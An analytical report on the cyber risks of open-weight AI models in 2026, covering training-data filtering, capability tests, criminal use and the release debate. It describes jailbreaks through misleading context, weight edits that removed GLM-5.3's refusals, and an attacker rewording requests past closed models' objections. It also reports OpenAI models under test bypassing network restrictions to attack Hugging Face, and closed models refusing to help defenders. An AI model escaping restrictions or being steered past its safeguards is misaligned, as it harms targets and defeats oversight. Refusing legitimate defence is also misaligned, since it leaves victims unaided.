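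O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public set of biology questions that stands in for weapons-related knowledge but is not itself dangerous. On the harder form of the test, the models did no better than chance, and their other abilities showed no loss. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing subject, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning did not give the models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

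Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which comes to roughly $100 at a few dollars per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is no great obstacle, and think the main difficulty is finding good training material. The makers of their test reported spending over $200,000 on its questions and the accompanying documents, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect. If that is right, filtering works by making the adversary find the missing knowledge. Nobody has measured how much that would cost in a realistic case.

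Filtering also failed to stop the models from answering correctly when they were given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied document. O'Brien and colleagues note that somebody who can find the right document could also just read it, so the model may add little in such cases. That seems fair for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a job that involves finding and combining hundreds of them.

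They also tried adding false biology to the training data, reasoning that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the false documents still exposed the models to enough of the subject to improve their guesses.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth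 of the computing power. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects.

Rathi and Radford then compared filtering with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Restoring the medical ability took about 13 times as much text after token filtering as after unlearning. After document filtering it took only 1.5 times as much, far below the tenfold gain that O'Brien and colleagues found over a different set of defences. The two teams used different subjects, models and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but it is risky to quote either figure as the general benefit of filtering.

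All these models are small by commercial standards. Rathi and Radford's largest had 1.8 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs well short of competitive quality. According to Casper and colleagues, however, OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss, a large model. Developers seldom publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to tell whether the method or its execution was at fault. A developer who discovers a gap in the filter after training may also have to start again.

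### Facts, skills and habits

Filtering training data has worked for biology and medicine but has worked badly for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They argue that precise facts come from a small, identifiable part of the training data. A tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, so the model can pick it up from almost anywhere in the data.

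Rathi and Radford offer a related reason, which is that insults consist largely of words a model has also seen in innocent sentences, so removing the insults leaves those words in the training data. A model that has never learned from technical medical terms, however, can treat them as unfamiliar. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions, because it could simply refuse the unfamiliar subject.

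Cyberattacks fall between these cases. Some of the relevant knowledge is specific, such as the details of a known flaw. But writing an exploit also requires reading code, working out what a program will do with an unexpected input, and fixing one's own mistakes, skills a model learns from ordinary programming. A developer could remove every published account of an attack from the training data and still have a model that is good at finding bugs, and removing the programming data as well would ruin the product.

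*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) marks hazardous passages in the training data instead of deleting them. For biology, general text was enough to preserve the model's ordinary knowledge. For cybersecurity, the researchers had to add 4,173 unmarked documents from the field, because legitimate security knowledge overlaps so much with the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise refuse too much. The effort of finding replacement material is also likely to be a weaker barrier in cybersecurity than in biology, since programmers and security teams publish so much of what they know.

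Filtering is even less useful against biased hiring. A model that ranks job applicants needs to read CVs and compare them with job descriptions, and no developer would filter out the data that teaches a model to read. The bias can come from patterns spread across huge numbers of unobjectionable documents, such as which names appear beside which occupations, so there is no set of dangerous pages to remove. A developer can train against the bias afterwards, but if that training only suppresses the bias, a later user's fine-tuning could bring it back. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

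### After the refusals are gone

Removing refusals adds no ability, so OpenAI also tried to find out how capable an adversary could make gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained it to be as strong as they could in biology, using web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI reported that the tampered versions did not reach "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger protections.

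This test is more useful for a release decision than counting refusals because it measures ability directly. But it covers only one model, from August 2025, and the company that wanted to release the model ran the test itself. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests before release. Testing only the safeguards as shipped can mislead because users who host a model themselves can get round them, as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, acknowledged about GLM-5.2.

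Researchers did the tampering in all these experiments. They showed that it is cheap, which makes it plausible that criminals do it too, although criminals can often misuse a model without tampering. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards, so tampering does happen outside laboratories. But some users want a model that never refuses so that they can write fiction or do legitimate security work. Since nobody monitors a model on a private computer, we can't infer from the number of modified models how many people have used one to commit a crime, or whether the crime would have failed without it.

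## Tests of what open-weight models can do in cyberattacks

A model that doesn't refuse harmful requests is dangerous only if it is capable of serious harm. Testers check this by giving open-weight models hacking tasks in isolated computer systems and comparing the results with those of closed models. The best open-weight model of June 2026 got only about a third of the way through a simulated attack on a company network. Its successor, released in August, built working exploits almost as often as a closed model that Anthropic had decided in April not to offer to the public.

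### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released before them. The models first attempted 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. The institute graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited a technical person who knew little about security, 25 required one to three years in the field, 19 required three to ten, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

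At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also tested whether models could sustain a long attack without help. Its experts had built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence. They estimate that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading closed models at hacking even when it was new.

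Combining the two tests, the institute estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. It puts less trust in the network result because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell why GLM-5.2 stalled. The model may have lacked a hacking skill needed for the next step, or it may have failed to keep track of a long task. In the second case, general improvements in how long models can work would get it further, even without training in hacking.

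Later in July the institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published the weights. According to the UK AISI / CAISI *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed every step in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

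The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. The institute ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

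An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help with a task the model sometimes gets right, since one success may be enough, but not with a step it can never do.

### What the simulated network leaves out

The simulated network has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its builders deliberately left a route through it. The model starts inside the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can break in.

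The missing alarms matter more in a long attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that each step carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the attacker out. The chance of finishing all 32 steps unnoticed would be

0.95³² ≈ 0.19,

so a model that completed every run in the simulation would succeed in fewer than one in five. Real steps are not equally noisy, and defenders miss alerts or respond late, so nobody can simply convert a simulated success rate into a real one.

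Some differences between these tests and real attacks favour the attacker. The models worked alone in the tests, whereas a moderately skilled criminal could help one past the step where it stalled. The UK institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and it thinks its results slightly understate their ability. An attacker with no particular target can also try many networks until one proves poorly defended. The UK AISI / CAISI assessment concludes only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Whether criminals have done this with open-weight models is disputed.

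Both institutes are government bodies and don't sell models. But CAISI has a national interest in the comparison, because its reports measure Chinese models against American ones while the Trump administration is considering regulating open models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

### Building a working exploit

After finding a flaw in software, an attacker still has to exploit it, and many flaws are very hard or impossible to exploit. ExploitBench, a public test developed at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well models can do this. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, a model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test scores the model on 16 milestones, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses.

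CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is the closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected security teams. GLM-5.2 also solved 39% of 285 hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 and 66% for Mythos Preview.

The milestone score can mislead because it gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24% when the British and American testers ran it for comparison. But Kimi K3 didn't reach the final milestone, the most serious kind of exploit, for any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models reached it for 20 on average.

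Z.ai began offering GLM-5.3 as a service on 14 August 2026 and released the weights two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). According to a Russian report on their study, Antipov's *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to zero.

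Fasano and colleagues also ran a harder private test on open-source programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of runs and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded at none of the 100 tasks. An attacker can run a model repeatedly, so even a 4% success rate is much more useful than none.

Rates from different testers can't be compared directly. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview scored 14%, far below the roughly 49% (20 of 41) that the most capable closed models achieved for the British and American testers. Those testers may have used newer models, allowed more time or set up the task differently. The near tie between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is more informative than either percentage, because the same team tested both.

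Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and evidence that a rival's open release is dangerous supports its own decision to restrict Mythos Preview. OpenAI has a similar interest. Its president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also benefits from a high score, because it makes its product look strong to customers. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai's own tests gave GLM-5.3 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Because Anthropic and Z.ai both benefit when GLM-5.3 appears capable, their agreement that it is capable is weaker support than it might seem.

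But testers with less at stake have found the same jump in ability. In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### Trials on current software

ExploitBench uses flaws that engineers have already fixed, and it tests V8 separately from the rest of Chrome. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and sells no models, tried GLM-5.3 on complete, up-to-date browsers running offline. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The model used only information available when each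 version came out. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary trials and building a realistic test environment. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a person could mount an attack for $1,000 only if somebody else had already done the preparation and shared it. The attacks on the newest versions also depended on a flaw that was not yet public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in the release of 27 October.

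Ament and colleagues spent a similar amount on Chrome and failed. GLM-5.3's exploits for V8 are not evidence that it can break into Chrome as people use it, because the finished browser has other defences around V8. They don't treat the failure as strong evidence of safety either, because the attempt might have succeeded with better instructions or a more capable model, such as Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

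GLM-5.3 has done more when an expert chose the target. An Anthropic researcher used it on a popular browser, which the company has not named. Within a day, the model had found several previously unknown flaws and built a working exploit, according to Antipov, and Anthropic told the developer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a working exploit from two flaws that were already public. That took eight hours, $20.40 in computing and about 20 minutes of a researcher's time. These are single demonstrations rather than success rates, but they suggest the model needs little supervision from someone who knows what to ask for.

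Scores for finding flaws are harder to interpret than scores for exploiting them. Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Mythos 5. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that when CyberGym's creators used models to look for new flaws, people had to check 759 crashes to confirm nine of them. Attackers and defenders who use such a model still have to check the crashes themselves or find a model that can.

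Memorised code can also inflate the scores. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the company reviewed. A model that remembers the original program can notice what someone has changed. This would help much less with a flaw that has been in the program from the start, since the remembered version contains it too. Closed models also used memorised code, so it probably distorts comparisons between models less than their absolute scores.

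Irregular's other test was closer to a full attack. The company gave GLM-5.3 a set of 13 scenarios, modelled on real incidents, that each required several stages that depended on one another. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It failed the other ten, so even the strongest open-weight model in August could not reliably run a complicated attack from start to finish.

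### What the safeguards stopped

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests whose malicious purpose was obvious. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. CAISI then gave it ten of the ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without mentioning a crime, and it refused none. It also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The refusals apparently depended more on a request's stated purpose than on the work it involved.

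If a model refused to write any exploits, security engineers couldn't use it to build the ones they need to check whether a flaw is serious. The developer of a closed model can approve these engineers and block everyone else, but a developer can't control who uses a model once it has been downloaded.

GLM-5.3 behaved much like its predecessor. In Anthropic's tests, it refused every direct order to attack a remote system, but when given misleading context it went ahead in 64% or 92% of trials, depending on the technique. After the researchers altered its weights to remove its refusals, it complied every time, with almost no loss of ability. The alteration took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400, which is several times the $500 reported for Kimi K2.5 but still an amount many individuals could afford.

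Fasano and colleagues say that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. This is a fair comparison for the misleading requests, although a company testing its own product against attacks it has chosen will tend to look good. The comparison doesn't extend to altering the weights, because outsiders don't have Claude's. Tests by two other organizations also support the finding about GLM-5.3. Irregular met no refusals in its 13 scenarios, and neither did Epoch's researchers, who told the model their work was a security exercise but otherwise acted as an attacker would.

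Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks for the British and American testers. The UK institute had earlier found that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the institute's short tasks, but not consistently enough to affect the results. An attacker using a recent open-weight model may therefore not need to spend even the $4,400.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

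Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Antipov reports that CAISI estimated the same model's lag at about four months.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
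| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 32-step simulated network | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several sets of hacking tasks combined | About 4 |
| CAISI, September 2026, as Antipov reports | GLM-5.3 | Several sets of hacking tasks combined | About 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. The UK institute estimated that the same model lagged closed models by four months on one test and almost seven on another. Epoch's index combines about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploit-building, according to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki. Epoch's estimate, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February 2026. But in Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, built almost no complete exploits, while GLM-5.3 built 50. Both findings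 can be right if GLM-5.3 did less well on other tests in the index.

Closed models have also improved unevenly, so how far behind an open-weight model appears depends on whether a tester compares it with one closed model or with the general trend. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen. If that is right, Mythos Preview reached in April a level that the trend would have predicted for November. An open-weight model that equalled it in August would be four months behind Mythos Preview but three months ahead of the trend.

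The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the day it came out and five months behind a month later, so a gap measured on the day of a strong release will be smaller than the average over a year. The lag in hacking may also differ from the lag in other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026.

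The gap gives defenders perhaps four to seven months of warning. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But the estimate is based on past gaps, and the UK institute warned in July that it could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

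The gap in ability is a poor measure of marginal risk. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards, such as filters, to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have been less helpful to an attacker than their scores imply. Mythos Preview was not available to the public. GLM-5.3's release might therefore help criminals more than its four-month lag suggests. None of these studies compared attackers using GLM-5.3 with similar attackers using the public closed models.

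### What further training adds

These tests measured models as their developers released them, except for a version of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic altered to remove its refusals. A determined adversary might also train a model to hack better, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the behavior that led to success.

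The result was reassuring at the time because the trained model was worse at hacking than OpenAI's closed o3 and not substantially better than other open-weight models, which anyone could already download. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this finding, but its staff were a strong stand-in for an attacker because they knew the model better than any outsider and had ample computing power.

Z.ai's experience a year later shows that further training can add much more. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze quotes Z.ai as saying that all the gains came from the training that followed. According to Axios, that training included practice at finding flaws in controlled environments. Z.ai said the model's ability to find and exploit flaws grew faster than the company had expected.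 GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos Preview at building complete exploits just two months after the release of GLM-5.2, which built almost none.

The two cases are consistent because Z.ai started from a much more capable base model than gpt-oss. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it can quickly improve a model that occasionally solves a task, but it has nothing to strengthen in one that never does. A developer releasing a stronger model therefore can't rely on OpenAI's result.

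Z.ai's success is weak evidence of what an individual offender could do by fine-tuning. The company spent $216 million on computing and had engineers to build practice environments, write automatic checks for each task and keep a very large model running through long attempts. The UK institute estimated that one long run with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that rate, running the model for 10,000 practice attempts of the same length would cost $460,000, not counting failed experiments or updating the weights. A state or a rich criminal group could afford that, but most individuals could not.

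Anyone who downloads the released model, whether a company or an individual offender, can build on it without repeating this work. The security firm Aikido has made a version of GLM-5.3 that searches for flaws on a customer's own machines, so the customer's code stays in-house. In Aikido's tests, the full-size GLM-5.3 found 25 of 32 known flaws in at least one of three runs, though Aikido has a commercial interest in the result.

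## Reports of open-weight models in real cyberattacks

Tests show that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, but not whether criminals use it to do so. Evidence of real use comes from download counts, criminal forums, attackers' computers and victims' reports. By late November 2026, these sources suggested that AI-assisted attacks were increasing and that open-weight models were one of the causes. However, the individual cases described in most detail involved closed models.

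### Six thousand modified models

In July 2026 the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers used labels such as "uncensored" to advertise that the models no longer refused requests. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) says people downloaded these models more than 22 million times in 30 days.

The 22 million downloads could overstate or understate the number of users. Software often downloads a new copy of a model whenever a rented machine starts up, so a company that starts 200 machines a day could account for 6,000 downloads in a month. One person may also try several models, or several compressed versions of the same one. In the other direction, someone can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers through a website.

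A download also doesn't mean an attack, since many people want such models for lawful purposes. Publishers choose the labels themselves, and a model that agrees to everything may still be too weak to help with a serious attack. A more useful count for cyberattacks would cover only modified copies of models that can build exploits. Some such copies exist. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, Anthropic found that several developers had published versions of GLM-5.3 without its refusals within days of its release. An attacker therefore doesn't need to repeat the work that cost Anthropic's researchers about $4,400.

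### What criminals sell to each other

Criminals who don't want to run a model themselves can buy access to one from sellers who advertise AI products built for crime. In February 2026 Google reported that some supposedly custom models were wrappers, which pass the customer's requests on to a commercial AI service. ThreatDown traced the infrastructure behind several criminal products and found that they ran on models rented from ordinary commercial providers. The provider can shut down a wrapper by finding and closing the seller's account.

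Other products run on downloaded weights. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, analyses more than 7,400 posts about AI on criminal forums. Over 77% were about getting public models to ignore their restrictions, and 22% were about models sold or shared as uncensored. About 30% of those uncensored products were public models with ready-made prompts, and the other 70% were open-weight models that somebody had fine-tuned to produce malicious material. Both kinds are on sale, so Google's finding is compatible with reports of purpose-built criminal models, although these are usually somebody else's models that the seller has adapted.

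These percentages describe what people discuss and sell, which may differ from what they use in attacks. When BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models, none produced a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts had a sound structure, but important parts didn't work. The company concluded that such models could save an experienced attacker time but couldn't make up for a beginner's lack of skill. It published these findings in June, two months before GLM-5.3 came out, so the products may have improved considerably since.

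Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) is much more alarming. In the first half of the year, the company, which monitors criminal forums and chat channels, counted over 22 million posts about using AI for crime. It reports that criminals have moved from asking for help in public to running purpose-built models on their own computers, and that these models produce working malicious code.

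Flashpoint notes that sellers flood these channels with repeated advertisements, so the number of posts is a poor guide to the number of criminals. The move to private computers is plausible but hard to confirm by reading forums. People who stop asking for help may have a model running at home, or they may have given up or gone back to a commercial service. BI.ZONE's finding on quality deserves more weight because the company tried the products. Flashpoint, BI.ZONE and ThreatDown all sell protection against these threats.

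### Fourteen companies and two closed models

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an attacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The unusually detailed account comes from OALABS Research, which obtained a copy of his files from a computer he was using to launch attacks. His requests were often vague, and the models supplied much of the skill he seemed to lack, from finding weaknesses to writing exploits and collecting data.

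In more than 1,000 sessions with one attacker, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He claimed to have permission for the work and reworded his request when a model objected. ThreatDown describes another attacker, with no background in industrial control systems, who used Claude against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The model identified the utility's control system as critical infrastructure and recommended a targeted attack on it, but the attack failed.

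These cases weaken the claim that criminals need open-weight models. Uren argues that the first man could now get the same help from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on his own machine, but nobody has tested this by repeating the attacks. Uren concludes that governments can't keep dangerous models away from criminals and should focus on securing computer systems.

But the safeguards on closed models have changed since Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025. According to The Next Web, SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on the later Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. As closed models become stricter, an open-weight model that rarely refuses becomes more useful to an attacker, so its marginal risk can rise even if its abilities stay the same.

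### More attacks on familiar weaknesses

For most of 2026, officials saw a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching surge in attacks. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by 22 September, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks could come within months. Experts had still not seen the exploitation of flaws increase in line with their discovery, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

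Three weeks later the agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model operate hacking tools and decide what to try next. Developers originally made it so that security teams could test their own systems. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups both use one such framework, which reportedly played a part in an attack on the European Commission in October.

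The agency's two November statements can both be right. The earlier one compared attacks with the large number of newly discovered flaws. The later one concerned weaknesses defenders already knew about, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected interface. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

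Attacks had become faster and cheaper. A framework can search exhaustively, adjust when something fails and keep going at any hour. Attackers can now find in minutes an exposed key that might have gone unnoticed for years. For marginal risk, the rise is evidence that AI makes existing kinds of attack cheaper, but not that it gives attackers new abilities.

The NCSC offered two explanations for the low cost: cheap, capable open models, and illegal resellers of access to AI services. Resold access matters to the debate over release because some attackers would buy stolen or resold accounts if open-weight models disappeared. The number would depend on the price and on how quickly developers closed the accounts. The NCSC's explanation doesn't show how much of the rise came from each source, so we can't use it to estimate how many attacks a restriction on weights would prevent.

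Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August and the rise began in September, so the release may have contributed to it. But the hacking frameworks were spreading too, and an attacker can connect one to many different models. The attacks the NCSC saw were noisy and so easy to detect. Its count may leave out more cautious attackers, and the agency warned that future frameworks might be quieter.

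### The argument over GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had already written on 29 September that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. The software developer jyn, who had published a similar warning about the model's smaller version, thought Anthropic was right despite its financial motive for discouraging the use of open models.

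Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and has often defended open-weight models, disagreed a week later. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces the main part of his argument. He argued that people had warned in April that Claude Mythos Preview would be disastrous in the wrong hands. GLM-5.3 had since reached that level of ability and anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, but there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that even if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden leap in risk.

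He also argued that public evidence linked most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models, and accepted that a real answer would take years, according to Blanco.

A month was a short time to judge, because attackers have to learn to use a model, victims have to notice the intrusion, and investigators have to publish their findings. The rise the NCSC described had already begun when Lambert wrote, but the agency didn't report it until seven weeks later.

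His conclusion about April has a different weakness. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, Project Glasswing had given defenders a chance to repair many flaws that an open-weight Mythos Preview could have exploited. A quiet September therefore can't show what would have happened without that preparation, or prove that Anthropic prevented a disaster by holding the model back.

Lambert had defended open models partly on the grounds that they lagged behind closed ones. In April, he wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that it was a blessing that open-weight models took 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones could do. GLM-5.3 took about four months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits, so defenders had less time than he had expected.

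Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, after disclosures of critical flaws led some people to call the month "Black October". The affected software included PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. He wrote that he largely stood by his argument, "but I'm nervous about it", and stressed that he was not a security expert. He now thought "fine" understated the expensive and disruptive repairs ahead, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability.

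The original warnings varied in strength. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. Anthropic said only that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". A lack of visible disaster counts against Wiblin's prediction more than against Anthropic's, which gave no date and allowed for milder outcomes.

Lambert did not concede that open-weight models had caused the predicted harm, and the October disclosures didn't show that they had. The Next Web reported that month that security researchers had found the PHP flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and had told the developers so they could fix them. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. A criminal using the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3 would still have to get victims to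 visit a malicious website.

The NCSC's November report fits his prediction of an acceleration fairly well. It fits his claim that little had changed much less well.

### An open-weight model in defence

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was internally testing some of its most advanced closed models when they bypassed restrictions on their network access, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) reports that several closed models failed to give Hugging Face's engineers useful help because their safety rules didn't distinguish between victim and attacker. The engineers then defended their systems with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines to analyse the attack and trace abnormal behaviour.

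CEPA, a think tank, says the model defused the danger, while Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, says only that it supported the emergency response. Either way, it did work that the defenders couldn't get a closed model to do.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng, writing in The Batch, called the incident a clear example of open models making defence easier. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, according to The Next Web. He argued that a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' files and demands payment, can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that quickly.

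Papadatos's objection shows the limits of this example. Hugging Face has AI engineers and the hardware to run a very large model, and most victims have neither. It also makes its money by hosting open models. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that smaller models could find and repair flaws more cheaply if security experts built them into well-designed systems. That would help organisations with less computing power. However, someone would still have to supply the expertise, and skilled attackers could build similar systems.

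Developers of closed models can approve defenders in advance, but an organisation under attack may not have time to apply. It also may not want to send records of the breach to an outside company, which in the Hugging Face case could have been the developer of the models attacking it.

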